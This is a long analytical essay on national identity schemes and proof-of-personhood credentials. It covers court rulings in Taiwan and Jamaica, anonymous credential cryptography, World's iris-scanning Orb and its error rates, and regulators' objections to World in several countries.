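Taiwan's Constitutional Court rejected a fingerprinting rule even though the legislature had enacted it by statute. A 1997 amendment to the Household Registration Act required everyone aged fourteen or over to give fingerprints when applying for a national identity card. Anyone who refused would get no card, which people needed to vote, apply for a passport or claim a labour pension, and often to open a bank account. The cabinet proposed deleting the rule in 2002 and 2005 because it might infringe basic rights, but the legislature kept it. Eighty-five legislators, led by the future president Lai Ching-te, then challenged it before the court, where the cabinet defended it.

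In *J.Y. Interpretation No. 603* (2005), Taiwan's Constitutional Court struck down the fingerprint requirement for national identity cards, relying on a right to self-determination of personal information much like the German one. It described fingerprints as a possible key to a person's complete file, because people leave them on whatever they touch and officials could compare those traces with a database. The court therefore held that a law collecting everyone's fingerprints must state its purpose, and that this law's failure to do so was itself unconstitutional.

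The court then tested the purposes the cabinet had offered during the case. The prints would not prevent forgery, since the new card had no space for them and the cabinet did not plan to make the database available for everyday checks. They also would not establish who a first-time applicant was, because officials would have to rely on other records for that. The court did not consider whether the prints could be used for deduplication, but the authorities had offered no figures on false applications to help it weigh that benefit.

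The strongest example Taiwan's cabinet gave was the identification of lost elderly people with dementia and of unknown bodies. It counted 2,796 such people in welfare institutions and about 200 such bodies a year. The Constitutional Court accepted that identifying them was an important public interest. But fingerprinting new applicants would not identify people whose identity was already unknown, and the court found it disproportionate to expose the whole population to the risk of leaks for the sake of future cases. The cabinet also cited polls in which about 80% of citizens approved. The judges noted that it had not supplied the polling material, and said that polls could not settle what the constitution means.

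The ruling still allowed the state to collect fingerprints on a large scale for a specific and important public interest if a statute named the purpose, prohibited other uses and provided safeguards. The legislators had challenged only the fingerprints, so the state issued the new cards with the national identity number on them. In 2022, the Taipei Times reported, a court held that requiring a man's card to show the names of his parents and spouse and his military service status was disproportionate.

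In January 2021 Taiwan's government suspended a plan for a new chip card after critics objected to its security risks and the lack of a dedicated law. It has since been testing a digital identity wallet. Nationality for All, a group that works on statelessness, describes the wallet as an authentication tool that does not itself establish legal identity. Taiwan has refused certain cards and kinds of data but has kept a lifelong number for everyone.

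### Jamaica: compulsory enrolment

Jamaica's government passed its National Identification and Registration Act in November 2017 with 268 amendments and the opposition absent, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *NIDS Timeline* (2019). Every citizen and ordinary resident would have had to enrol, and refusing without a reasonable excuse would have been an offence. The database would have held each person's photograph, fingerprints, signature, and tax, passport, driver's licence and health fund numbers, and possibly their iris scans and blood type. Public bodies would have had to demand the new number or card before providing goods or services.

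Julian Robinson, an opposition member of parliament, sued before the Act came into force. He supported a national identification system in principle and challenged only how this one worked. In April 2019 three judges of the Supreme Court of Jamaica struck down the whole Act in *Robinson v Attorney General of Jamaica*.

The judges asked whether the state had justified each restriction of a right and had restricted the right as little as possible. Compulsory collection of biographic and biometric data failed that test because the government had not shown that fraud was widespread or that existing documents were inadequate. Chief Justice Bryan Sykes also found the safeguards too weak. No independent body would audit the authority, outside organisations could gain access to the database, and a company that misused the information faced a maximum fine of 500,000 Jamaican dollars, which it might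 treat as a cost of doing business. He also found unequal treatment, since residents would need the number for public services while foreigners would not.

Both sides relied on the Indian Supreme Court's 2018 judgment, which largely upheld Aadhaar, a national number linked to fingerprints and iris scans. Sykes distinguished the two schemes because the Indian majority had found that Aadhaar collected minimal data, kept them in separate systems and did not record why someone's identity was being checked, whereas the Jamaican Act would have allowed officials to link government databases through the number. The Indian majority's description of Aadhaar may not have been accurate. Justice David Batts preferred the dissent of the Indian judge D. Y. Chandrachud, who had objected that the scheme reduced a person's many identities to a twelve-digit number.

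The Jamaican judges did not turn that objection to the identifier itself into a rule. Sykes and Batts both held that the section assigning every person a unique number violated no right on its own. Sykes added that a single number cannot reveal anyone's activities unless something collects data about its use. Batts objected most firmly to compulsion, writing that people's blood, fingerprints and likenesses belong to them and that the state may not take these without consent. He objected on principle, not because of cost or a missing statute, but his objection protects consent and does not rule out a universal number.

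Jamaica's Parliament passed a replacement, the *National Identification and Registration Act 2021*, which makes enrolment voluntary. This answers the main objection in *Robinson* only if people who do not enrol can still use public services. Batts accepted that a public body may ask people to prove who they are, but he would not let the state make one card or number the only proof it accepts. Sykes wrote that even a voluntary scheme would have needed stronger protection for the data. In Kenya, by contrast, the High Court ruled in 2020 that the government could introduce its national number only once an adequate legal framework was in place.

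## The case for anonymous personhood credentials

The ID number schemes that failed in Jamaica, Britain and the Philippines would all have let an official use a number to find a person. Adler and colleagues meant their personhood credential to make that impossible, even for the issuer. The 32 authors disagreed about whether to build on government documents, biometrics or social ties, and endorsed no particular system. Two of the three corresponding authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded the company behind World.

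### The two requirements

Adler and colleagues' first requirement is that each issuer give each person no more than one credential. The issuer checks this at enrolment, but because people can later lose or sell a credential, it must also either let credentials expire or periodically check that the original holder still has theirs.

The other requirement is unlinkable pseudonymity, which must hold even if the issuer and the services pool their records. A service learns only that someone holds a valid credential and, if that person agrees, that they have not yet used it there.

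Without the limit, the operator with 10,000 accounts could collect 10,000 credentials from one issuer, and all of them would pass. Without pseudonymity, every site that asked for proof of personhood could use the credential like the number in Ana's three files, including sites that have no information about her today.

The requirements are also in tension, because the issuer must keep some record of everyone it has enrolled to enforce the limit, but must keep as little as possible to protect privacy. Adler and colleagues suggest that the issuer keep a list of the passports or tax numbers people have enrolled with, but not record which credential each person received.

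They expect the limit to hold against AI because AI systems cannot pass for a person offline and cannot break modern cryptography. Both assumptions could fail. An official may accept a forged document, and a person or program may find a weakness in the cryptographic scheme.

Each service can set its own limit on how much one credential can be used. In 2017, bots sent the US Federal Communications Commission nearly 18 million comments about its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. If the commission had accepted only one comment per credential, the senders would have needed nearly 18 million credentials. A social network might instead allow each credential three accounts that nobody can link to one another.

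### What happens on the phone

Suppose Ana wants to join the discussion forum from the earlier example. Her phone generates a secret, a long random number that never leaves the phone. It then computes H(secret), where H is a one-way hash function, like the F that produces nullifiers. Ana shows the issuer her passport. The issuer checks that nobody has already enrolled with it, adds the passport number to a private list, and adds H(secret) to a public registry. Adler and colleagues describe a registry of public keys, each paired with a private key that only the holder has, but hashes also work.

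When Ana signs up for the forum, her phone computes a nullifier, H(secret, forum), which serves as her pseudonym there. The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof that she knows the secret behind one of the hashes in the registry and that the pseudonym comes from the same secret. If the proof is valid and the pseudonym is new, the forum opens the account.

The proof has to cover both facts together. Otherwise, Ana could prove that she held a registered secret and then invent a new pseudonym for each account. The forum also sends a fresh random number for the phone to build into each proof, so that nobody can copy an old proof and reuse it.

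| | The issuer | The forum |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's passport | Sees it at enrolment | Never sees it |
| H(secret) | Adds it to the registry | Knows only that it is one of the entries |
| H(secret, forum) | Never sees it | Stores it with her account |
| The secret | Never sees it | Never sees it |
| When Ana uses the credential | Does not know | Knows only about her visits to the forum |

Suppose the issuer broke its promise, recorded which registry entry was Ana's and shared everything with the forum. They still could not match her passport to her account, because nobody can compute H(secret, forum) from H(secret). Ana's privacy therefore depends on her phone keeping the secret, not on the issuer keeping its promise. The secret must also be random. If phones derived it from passport numbers, the issuer could hash every number on its list with the forum's name and find everyone's pseudonym.

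The forum does learn which issuer vouched for Ana, so if that issuer has enrolled only 40 people, the forum can narrow her down to those 40. Adler and colleagues also acknowledge that sites could still track her through her browser, as they do now.

### A banned user tries to return

Suppose Ben sells fake concert tickets on the forum under the pseudonym 7F3, and the forum bans 7F3. He gets a new email address, phone number and internet connection, which would defeat many bans today. But when he tries to sign up again, his phone still computes 7F3, and the forum refuses him. If he makes up a new secret, its hash is not in the registry, so he cannot produce a valid proof. If he asks the issuer for another credential, it finds his passport number on its list and refuses. The forum never learns who he is, and the ban does not follow him to an online marketplace, where he has a different pseudonym.

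Ben's best option is to tell the issuer, falsely, that he has lost his phone. People who really lose their phones need a replacement credential, so the issuer should cancel the old entry and add a new one. But a new secret gives Ben a new pseudonym, which the forum does not recognise. And if the issuer has kept no record of which entry is his, it cannot cancel the old one, so he ends up with two credentials.

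Adler and colleagues accept that the limit is weaker when credentials are easy to replace. They suggest back-up codes, which could restore the old secret and with it Ben's ban. They also suggest short expiry periods, so that someone who loses a credential soon gets another anyway. But this would wipe out every ban at renewal unless people had to keep the same secret.

### Standards and software since 2024

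Adler and colleagues left the choice of cryptography open. Kalos and Bernstein (2026) specify one option in detail in *BBS per Verifier Linkability*, a draft for the internet's Crypto Forum Research Group. They trace the idea of pseudonyms made from secret and public parts to a 1985 article by the cryptographer David Chaum. The issuer signs the holder's secret without seeing it, and the holder later proves that they have such a signature, so the system needs no public registry. The issuer also adds its own random data to the secret, so that a thief who copies another person's part of it cannot enrol with that part and take over the person's pseudonyms.

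The draft of 29 June 2026 is unfinished, and parts of its security analysis are still notes for later. Kalos and Bernstein also expect that a powerful quantum computer could break unlinkability for people who use the credential at more services than it has built-in secrets. Unlinkability also depends on keeping the secret private. In one of their examples, a regulator could require buyers of hazardous chemicals to hand over the secret behind their pseudonyms, and could then link all their purchases, although the sellers could not.

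The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, argued in *Balancing online trustworthiness and anonymity with personhood credentials* that existing standards for digital credentials suit the two requirements well. One of Adler's co-authors worked there, so this is not independent support. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) formally defines resistance to Sybil attacks and unlinkability, and gives constructions that satisfy both definitions. It combines personhood credentials with relationship credentials, which people issue to one another as evidence of their reputation and real-world dealings.

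Developers have tried the same combination. LF Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* describes a 2025 demonstration by a branch of the Linux Foundation and its partners, in which two programmers, Alice and Bob, meet at an event and issue each other relationship credentials. Alice then gains contributor access to a software project by presenting her personhood credential and the relationship credential Bob issued her.

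The foundation plans to use this approach first for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. LF Decentralized Trust's *The First Person Linux Kernel Maintainer Verification Project* (2026) announced a session on replacing the system kernel developers use to vouch for one another's encryption keys. In *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, a talk in Prague in October, Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) linked the work to the attack on XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool into which a trusted contributor slipped a backdoor. LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* (2026) reports that the First Person Cooperative, founded in October 2025, wants to build a global network on the same model. But the kernel is an easier test than an anonymous public forum, because many of its maintainers already know one another and want credit for their work.

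### What the issuer checks

Every issuer needs a root, the evidence it uses to decide that an applicant is a real person it has not already enrolled. A state could offer a credential to everyone with a tax number, but some people have more than one, as happened with American Social Security numbers, so the issuer would need a further check.

Passports are harder to collect in quantity than library cards, and many contain a chip with digitally signed data that a private issuer can check without the state's help. Many American driver's licences have no chip, so a remote issuer has to rely on a photograph of the card, which AI can fake.

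Biometrics could reach almost everyone, including the roughly 850 million people who have no official identity document. World uses iris scans for this reason. But the issuer handles sensitive data, everyone has to trust the scanner, and error rates may differ between groups.

An issuer can also rely on a social graph, a map of who vouches for whom. Vouching is good evidence that a person exists but weak evidence that they don't already have a credential, because someone with separate circles of friends can get one through each.

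*A Landscape Survey of Private Digital Credentials* (Larkin and DiResta, 2026) compared private issuers that use these roots. World reported 17.8 million verified people at the end of 2025. Proof of Humanity, which requires a public video and a voucher from an existing member, had just over 20,000 registrations. BrightID, which uses a social graph, had 32,447 verified users in its largest application. Humanity Protocol, which scans palms, claimed more than eight million identities, but its founder said in a leaked recording that it had actually verified close to one million people.

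By contrast, the American company ID.me reported 157 million users. It stores identity documents and face images centrally and passes details such as a name or age to the organisation that asks, so it does not offer unlinkable pseudonymity. It probably grew so large more because the tax authority and other government agencies use it than because people prefer its design. Larkin and DiResta similarly argue that digital wallets are useful only if banks, employers and platforms accept the issuers behind the credentials.

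### What five issuers do to the limit

Adler and colleagues reject a system with only one issuer, because anyone who objected to its methods would have to accept them or go without a credential. They also reject unlimited credentials, which would make it impossible to enforce limits on each person. They prefer several issuers, each with its own limit on credentials.

If a service accepts k issuers and allows a accounts per credential, one person can open up to k × a accounts there. With five issuers and one account per credential, the limit is five. The operator who wants 10,000 accounts then needs credentials from 2,000 people instead of 10,000, and Ben can return to the forum four times after his first ban. If the forum allows three accounts per credential, the limit is fifteen.

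Whether five credentials per person is too many depends on the service. For a site that fights spam, five accounts per person instead of one would make little difference. But in the vote on the bus route, 801 people using all five credentials would outvote 4,000 residents using one each, by 4,005 votes to 4,000.

The service can lower the limit by accepting fewer issuers, but that shuts out people who hold credentials only from the others. It could choose issuers whose members rarely overlap, such as two states that each require residence, which brings the limit back to nearly one. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also ask one another whether an applicant has already used it, but some people choose one issuer because they want to avoid another.

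All these figures hold only if the issuers are honest and competent. If one of the five enrols invented people, an operator can open any number of accounts at every service that accepts that issuer's credentials, and unlinkability makes the false accounts hard to trace. A public registry provides a rough check, since outsiders can see whether an issuer has more entries than there are people eligible to enrol.

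### Whom people would trust as issuer

The main evidence about users comes from *Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation* (Ide and Sharma, 2025), which reports interviews with 23 people in October 2024, nearly all in the United States, the EU or Britain. Participants, recruited through social media and online work platforms, watched an explanatory video, discussed six uses ranging from banking to AI chatbots, and then answered a survey about their preferences. Governments were the most trusted issuers for every use, followed by nonprofit organisations. Some also accepted private companies as issuers for social media and chatbots.

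*Verifying Humanness*, a later presentation by Ide and Sharma covering 27 participants, reported that preferences differed more sharply between uses. Participants still trusted governments most overall, but for social media they preferred private companies under oversight. One participant did not want "another layer of surveillance" just to log into Instagram. For health and financial claims, participants favoured supervised nonprofits or regulated companies.

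These results support the idea of several issuers, although each issuer a service accepts raises its limit. But the evidence is thin. The first study had 23 participants, of whom 87% had a degree and 65% had a background in technology, and they responded to a video rather than a working credential.

The interviews also suggest that a mathematical guarantee may not win people's trust. One woman who had heard of World's iris scans said she would stay with email because she knew what the provider kept. Another participant proposed that several companies hold the same synchronised information about each user so that they could catch one another misusing it, although the cryptography is meant to prevent that kind of sharing. Adler and colleagues themselves left open how non-experts could check that an issuer was keeping its promises.

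### Four risks and the proposed remedies

Adler and colleagues discuss four areas in which personhood credentials could do harm, beginning with access. People may lack the right document or phone, or give up after repeated checks, and refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. Adler and colleagues want services to accept credentials that their users can realistically get, and issuers to test their fallback procedures. They also think credentials would exclude fewer people if services required them only for extra features, not basic use.

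Credentials may also inhibit free expression. People may hold back if they merely suspect that a credential can be traced to their name, much as the German judges of 1983 feared that people would stay away from an assembly. Readers may dismiss posts by unverified users, and a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. Adler and colleagues offer fewer remedies here, mainly cryptographic privacy and efforts to help people understand it. They leave open whether people should have a right to several verified pseudonyms, which matters to those who would otherwise lose a second account.

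Credentials could also concentrate power. Issuers may choose which services can use their credentials, and large services choose which issuers to accept. Some issuers are tied to a cryptocurrency, which gives them financial interests of their own. Proposed remedies include collecting as little data as possible, publishing software, requiring independent audits, and giving people a right to have their data erased. Adler and colleagues also suggest a global consortium modelled on ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names.

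The last area is attack and error. An issuer could create false credentials for its own use, criminals could buy or steal real ones, and a dishonest site could ask people to upload a passport, supposedly to renew their credential. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, attempts to break the system before criminals do, and reliable ways to recover a lost credential. A standard renewal procedure would also make fraudulent requests easier to spot.

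Cryptography stops the forum and the issuer from connecting Ana's account to her passport, but it cannot make an issuer enrol a refugee or stop a dominant platform from accepting only one issuer. Those protections depend on regulators, auditors and courts.

### The alternative to anonymous credentials

Adler and colleagues think these risks are worth taking because they expect a worse outcome without anonymous credentials. If AI-driven deception overwhelms online services, they argue, institutions may turn to identity checks that link a person's legal name to a complete record of what they do online. They cite a Chinese government proposal to tie online activity to legal identities.

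Identity checks have spread since then, though partly to protect children. Larkin and DiResta describe laws that make platforms check users' ages, and companies such as Yoti that do so by examining a face or a government document. A personhood credential would not satisfy those laws because it does not show its holder's age. Other anonymous credentials could prove age without revealing a name, and Adler and colleagues regard personhood credentials as one type of anonymous credential.

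Their prediction also depends on sites choosing an anonymous credential over an identity document. They concede that companies may steer people towards easier but less private methods. They want governments to encourage services to accept personhood credentials wherever a legal name is unnecessary, and they ask whether a service barred from demanding government identification should be allowed to demand a government-issued personhood credential.

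The case is therefore strongest for services that already ask for a passport but don't need to know the user's name. It is weaker for a site that now lets anyone in, because the credential would add a condition of entry instead of replacing a more intrusive check.

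## The case for a worldwide biometric check: World and the Orb

World was already issuing something close to a personhood credential when Adler and colleagues published their paper in 2024. Its builders want one check that works for everyone alive, so that nobody can collect credentials from several issuers. A single list of everyone enrolled has to record a trait that almost everyone has and hardly anyone can change, and World chose the iris.

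Sam Altman, Alex Blania and Max Novendstern conceived World, and Tools for Humanity, the company Blania runs, develops it. They launched it as Worldcoin in July 2023, after two years of trials, and gave people some of its cryptocurrency, WLD, for having their eyes scanned. The Orb, a spherical scanner, photographs a person's face and irises. Someone who has not enrolled before receives a World ID, which they can use to prove to websites that they are a unique human.

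### Why World built its own scanner

*Solving PoP at Scale*, part of Worldcoin's white paper, calls for a check that admits people of any nationality or income, detects when someone registers twice, and yields a credential that is hard to sell, steal or lose. It rules out online accounts and vouching schemes because one person can pass several times, and adds that AI may soon build convincing networks of fake friends.

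Their main argument against state documents is that more than half the world's population, by their figure, has none that can be verified digitally. Elsewhere, forged documents are easy to buy, and corrupt officials can issue real ones. The usual check also gives sensitive data to a verification company. Documents don't establish uniqueness either, because people renew them and change address, so software that tries to match one person's documents often mistakes one person for two, or two people for one.

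Worldcoin concedes that passports with chips avoid the privacy problem, since a phone can read the signed data, check it and submit only a hash of it. The remaining objection is that too few people have such documents. That is a good reason not to rely on passports alone, but a poor reason to refuse them from people who have them. World needs a method that covers everyone because its intended uses are worldwide, such as giving every person an equal share of a currency or a basic income. A forum trying to keep out spam could accept passports from some users and another form of proof from the rest.

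Preventing people from enrolling twice is harder than unlocking a phone by face. A phone compares a face with one stored template and only has to tell its owner from whoever else picks it up. Deduplication compares each new user with everyone already enrolled, so the risk of a false match grows as more people enrol. Worldcoin estimates that face recognition, even in ideal conditions, would wrongly refuse more than ten percent of new users once billions had enrolled. Fingerprints wear down and people can alter them with cuts, while DNA would reveal far more than an issuer needs to know. The iris is detailed, stable and hard to modify.

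A phone also gives control of the camera to the person who may want to cheat. Worldcoin's *World ID*, another part of the white paper, explains that nobody can be sure an ordinary phone is running the right software or showing a real camera image. The Orb therefore has several kinds of camera and its own light sources, and it checks for a living person on the device itself. Worldcoin accepts that no hardware is perfectly secure and aims to make each successful attack expensive.

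### One enrolment, from the eye to the list

The Orb photographs a person's face and both irises, then converts each iris image into an iris code, a string of bits used to compare eyes. According to Worldcoin's *Biometrics*, software applies a set of filters to the image, each responding to texture of a certain width and direction. Each response has a strength and a phase, which is the pattern's position within its cycle. The software ignores the strength, which varies with lighting and focus, and uses two bits to record which quarter of the cycle the phase falls in. Neighbouring quarters differ in only one bit, so a small measurement error flips at most one.

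The resulting codes are 12,800 bits long, according to *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024), which describes the comparison system designed for World. Each code has a mask that marks the bits an eyelash or eyelid has made unreliable. To compare two codes, the software ignores any bit marked in either mask and calculates the share of the remaining bits that differ. If the new code were 10110010 and the stored one 10010011, with the last bit masked, one of the seven usable bits would differ, or about 14%. Codes from two different eyes differ in about half their bits. The system treats a share below a fixed threshold as a match. It tries 31 slightly rotated versions of each code because people tilt their heads.

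Anyone holding the whole list of iris codes could compare it with another iris database and find out who had enrolled. World kept the codes in plain text until May 2024, then moved to secret sharing, which splits each value into random-looking pieces. To share the number 1 among three parties, for instance, the Orb could pick 50,000 and 12,000 at random and make the third number 3,537. These add up to 65,537, which equals 1 because the system counts in cycles of 65,536. None of the three numbers on its own gives any hint of the original.

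The parties can still compute with the pieces. Bloemen and colleagues write each usable bit as +1 or −1 and each masked bit as 0, then multiply the two codes position by position and add up the results. Positions that agree contribute +1 and positions that differ −1, so with m usable bits and d differences the sum is m − 2d. The codes match if d/m is below the threshold r, or equivalently if the sum exceeds (1 − 2r) × m. Three cooperating parties can calculate this sum with very little communication, however long the codes are. In Bloemen and colleagues' example of a million stored codes, this cut the traffic from about 3 gigabytes to 2 megabytes.

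The parties also combine the results before revealing anything, so they learn whether Ana matches anyone but not whom. With eight high-end graphics processors each, they made 4.29 billion comparisons a second, enough to check both of Ana's eyes at every rotation against 18 million people in about a quarter of a second.

Bloemen and colleagues acknowledge that this protection requires at least two of the three parties to be honest, because two who pooled their pieces could rebuild the codes. It also assumes that all three follow the protocol, even if they try to learn what they can from the data they handle. Bloemen and colleagues say they could adapt the protocol to withstand parties who cheat.

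Even if every comparison is correct, one person may be able to enrol more than once, as Wang, Wu and Zhang (2026) show in *BioBind*, a proposal for a stricter enrolment protocol. If someone opens two enrolments before the list has recorded either, both can correctly be found unique. If they can have one code checked and a blank one stored, they can enrol as often as they like. World says it stores the same pieces it has just checked, which should prevent the second trick, but Wang and colleagues found that its published protocol does not let outsiders verify what goes onto the list. They examined published designs, not the running system, so their finding is not evidence that anyone has cheated.

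### How often would the Orb turn away an honest person?

The white paper takes one of its error rates from John Daugman, who invented the iris code. In his system, two different eyes match by mistake at a rate p of 1.1 in ten million comparisons. If N people have enrolled, the chance that a newcomer falsely matches at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)^N. World has about 18 million users, so p × N is 1.98, and a system that checked only one eye would refuse about 86% of honest newcomers.

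Checking both eyes can make false matches much rarer or slightly more common, depending on the rule. Under an "either eye" rule, the system refuses a newcomer if one eye matches. Under a "both eyes" rule, it refuses them only if their left and right eyes both match the same enrolled person. If errors in the two eyes are independent, the probability of a false match on both is p², or about 1.2 in 100 trillion.

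| Rule | Honest newcomer refused, 18 million enrolled | Honest newcomer refused, 8 billion enrolled | Repeat enrolment missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eye only | 86% | Almost certain | 1 in 7,100 |
| Either eye matches | 98% | Almost certain | 1 in 51 million |
| Both eyes match | 1 in 4.6 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,600 |

The last column uses Daugman's other rate, 1.4 in 10,000, for failing to recognise an eye the system has seen before. This rate does not grow with the list, because a returning person only has to avoid matching their own earlier code. Worldcoin concludes that enrolling billions of people requires the both-eyes rule, although the rule misses more repeat enrolments. That seems a sensible trade-off, because an operator relying on chance would need about 36 million scans to get 10,000 extra World IDs.

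The both-eyes rule helps more when the two eyes' false matches are more independent. Suppose that when one eye falsely matches a stranger, the other has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching the same stranger, perhaps because both scans were poor. A newcomer's risk of wrongful refusal would be only 0.2% with 18 million people enrolled, but about 59% with 8 billion. These figures support World's claim at its present size much better than its claim to work for the whole world. Even with full independence, enrolling 8 billion people one after another would produce roughly 390,000 wrongful refusals.

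The rates also vary between systems. A leading algorithm from the Japanese company NEC makes fewer false matches than Daugman's but fails to recognise a known eye 4.5% of the time, so under the both-eyes rule about one repeat enrolment in eleven would succeed. Worldcoin wrote that its algorithm performed close to Daugman's figures outside the laboratory. None of these rates covers people who try to disguise their eyes, and the Orb's other sensors have to detect those disguises. In a test by Wang and colleagues on faces rather than irises, people who deliberately changed their appearance got past the duplicate check in 1.8% of attempts.

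### What World ID 4.0 changed

Once the comparison finds no match, Ana gets an entry in a public registry. In the original design, the entry was a public key, and her phone kept the matching private key. When she used her World ID at a service, her phone sent a zero-knowledge proof and her fixed nullifier for that service, much as in the forum example. Worldcoin called the Orb the only trusted component because nothing after enrolment depended on the project's permission.

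When people lost their phones and got a new key from the Orb, they also got new nullifiers. This caused the same problem as the replacement credentials of Ben, the banned ticket seller. Worldcoin admitted that this would limit uses that needed long-lasting nullifiers, such as reputation or one-off rewards.

World ID 4.0, which World announced in April 2026, gives each person an account. The earlier credential belonged to the device a person used at enrolment, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. An account can hold keys for several devices, and its owner can add or replace those keys.

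The nullifier now depends on the account's position in the registry rather than on any key, so replacing a key does not change it. But a service could run through positions as easily as passport numbers, so the protocol mixes in a secret that no single computer holds. World ID's *nullifier.rs*, a file of the published source code, sets out the steps:

1. Ana's phone combines her account's position with the identities of the service and the action, then scrambles the result with a random number.
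2. It proves in zero knowledge that it holds a valid key for an account in the registry.
3. Several servers, each with a piece of the secret, process the scrambled value without being able to read it. A minimum number of them must answer.
4. The phone removes its random number from the combined answer, which leaves the nullifier.

World ID's developer documentation, *world_id_primitives*, defines the nullifier as a one-time identifier for one user, one service and one action. If the city holds one vote on a bus route and another on parking, Ana has a different nullifier for each. The city can refuse a second vote from her on either question but cannot tell from the nullifiers that she voted on both. A forum that needs to recognise her when she returns uses a separate, reusable identifier called a session.

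The system now depends on the servers, whereas the original design did not require trust in any such group. If too few servers respond, nobody can make a nullifier. If enough of their operators colluded, they could reconstruct the secret, calculate the nullifiers of all 18 million accounts and link each person's actions across services, though they would still need other information to put a name to an account.

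### Adoption and money

In April 2026 World reported about 17.9 million sign-ups, barely more than its figure for the end of 2025. If the two figures count the same thing, enrolment had become very slow. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* put around 1.1 million of the sign-ups in North America and cited analysts who called the programme "problematic on many levels" because of its security and governance. World has increasingly turned to partners for growth. Tinder offers a badge to users with a World ID, Docusign is testing the ID for signatures, and Okta and Vercel want to use it to show that a human approved what an AI agent did.

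World ID now has three levels, based on a selfie, a government document or an iris scan, and each partner company chooses which to require. The selfie and document levels make enrolment easier but use methods the white paper rejected. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that the strongest level, Proof of Human, still requires an Orb. A service that accepts a selfie cannot rely on the error rates in the table.

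In October 2026 World began selling its checks to employers and banks. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call* (Torpey, 2026) describes a Zoom feature that compares the face image from a participant's Orb visit with a new selfie and with frames from the video call. If all three match, a badge appears beside the participant. The badge lasts 24 hours, but the employer can extend it for up to 30 days. The longer it lasts, the weaker it is as evidence of who is on a particular call. The check uses the face rather than the iris because it only has to compare a person with themselves.

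World launched the feature alongside a package for banks. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes the package as combining liveness checks, cryptographic credentials and verification of AI agents. No bank had publicly signed up. Some of the first companies to try the Zoom product have a financial interest in World. Bain Capital's crypto arm joined a $135 million purchase of WLD in May 2025, and Pantera Capital led a further $52.5 million purchase in July 2026. Their use of the product is therefore weaker evidence of demand than a bank's would be. Tools for Humanity had told staff of layoffs in June, and by October WLD had lost about 95% of its peak value.

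Torpey also points out that Altman's other company, OpenAI, makes video tools that help create the problem World sells protection against. That gives people a reason to distrust Altman's motives, but it doesn't affect whether the Orb can tell two people apart.

### What regulators objected to

Bavaria took the lead in Europe because World's European headquarters is in Germany. BayLDA (2024), the state's data protection authority for the private sector, had been investigating since the spring of 2023 and announced its decision in December 2024. In the full decision, BayLDA (2025) reprimanded the Worldcoin Foundation for storing iris codes in plain text from 24 July 2023 to 14 May 2024. This breached the requirement for adequate security in Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. BayLDA also ordered the foundation to erase iris codes collected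 without a sufficient legal basis and to obtain explicit consent for some steps in future. Escudé Macià (2024) reported that the erasure order covered all the data World had gathered in Spain.

Coinspeaker's *German Regulator Orders World App to Delete All Biometric Data, Firm Appeals* reports that World appealed, replying that the decision concerned outdated technology, that it no longer stored iris codes and that it had deliberately deleted the old ones. This is a good answer to the reprimand, which covers a period that had already ended, but not to the complaint about legal basis, because collecting data without one is unlawful however well the collector protects the data afterwards.

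The harder legal issue is whether the secret-shared pieces are still personal data. No single party can read them, which supports World's view that they are anonymous. But the system exists to recognise Ana if she comes back, and the parties can together do that for as long as they keep the pieces. A full right to erasure also conflicts with World's promise of one World ID per person, because Ana could have her pieces deleted and then enrol again as a new person.

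In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority had already ordered World to stop collecting data there for up to three months, under a GDPR procedure for urgent cases. People had complained that World gave them too little information, scanned minors and did not let them withdraw their consent. A Spanish court declined to suspend the order, and the company later promised to stay out of Spain until the Bavarian decision or the end of the year.

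The central objection in Kenya was that people were paid to register. They received tokens worth about 7,000 shillings (roughly $50), and more than 350,000 had registered within a week of the 2023 launch, according to CIPIT's *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination*, a commentary from Strathmore University in Nairobi. IAPP's *Worldcoin case a watershed moment for data protection in Kenya* adds that the privacy notice was in English, the first language of less than 4% of Kenyans. Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional law organisation, and others took the case to court.

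In May 2025, Justice Roselyne Aburili of the High Court of Kenya ruled against World in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025). She ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected in Kenya. She also barred it from collecting more without the impact assessment required by section 31 of Kenya's Data Protection Act, or by using cryptocurrency to obtain consent. The Katiba Institute has since welcomed the deletion of the data. The ruling does not forbid iris scanning, so World could in principle return if it completed a proper assessment and stopped offering tokens for consent.

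The Philippines' National Privacy Commission took a similar view of payment in October 2025, when it ordered World to stop because the tokens put "undue influence" on people and made their consent invalid. A person who spends the $50 in a day still cannot replace their irises, and the sum is most persuasive to those who can least afford to refuse it. These objections hold even if, as a defender of World could say, people accept money for many things and $50 is a fair price for a few minutes in front of a camera. World also had a practical reason to pay, since a World ID was of little use before many services accepted it.

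In May 2024 Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop scanning because its collection of face and iris images was "unnecessary and excessive". This would be the hardest objection for World to answer, because neither better encryption nor getting consent without paying for it would be enough. World would have to show that the purpose justifies the scan and that no less intrusive method would work. The argument in its white paper shows this only for services that need to count everyone in the world exactly once.

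Consent may also become an issue in the workplaces where World now wants to put its Orbs. Torpey quotes a sales presentation that offers employers an Orb in the office "so that any employee can verify their World ID". European regulators generally doubt that employees can freely refuse a request from their employer, who controls their pay.

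## The case for building on government identity

World's white paper objected to state documents mainly because too few people have one that a phone can check. Where a civil register lists nearly everyone, that objection is much weaker, and a company that scans eyes there repeats work the state has already done. Supporters of government identity want to use the register as the basis for proof of personhood. European Union law already requires every member state to offer its residents an identity wallet.

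### What a state can do that a private issuer cannot

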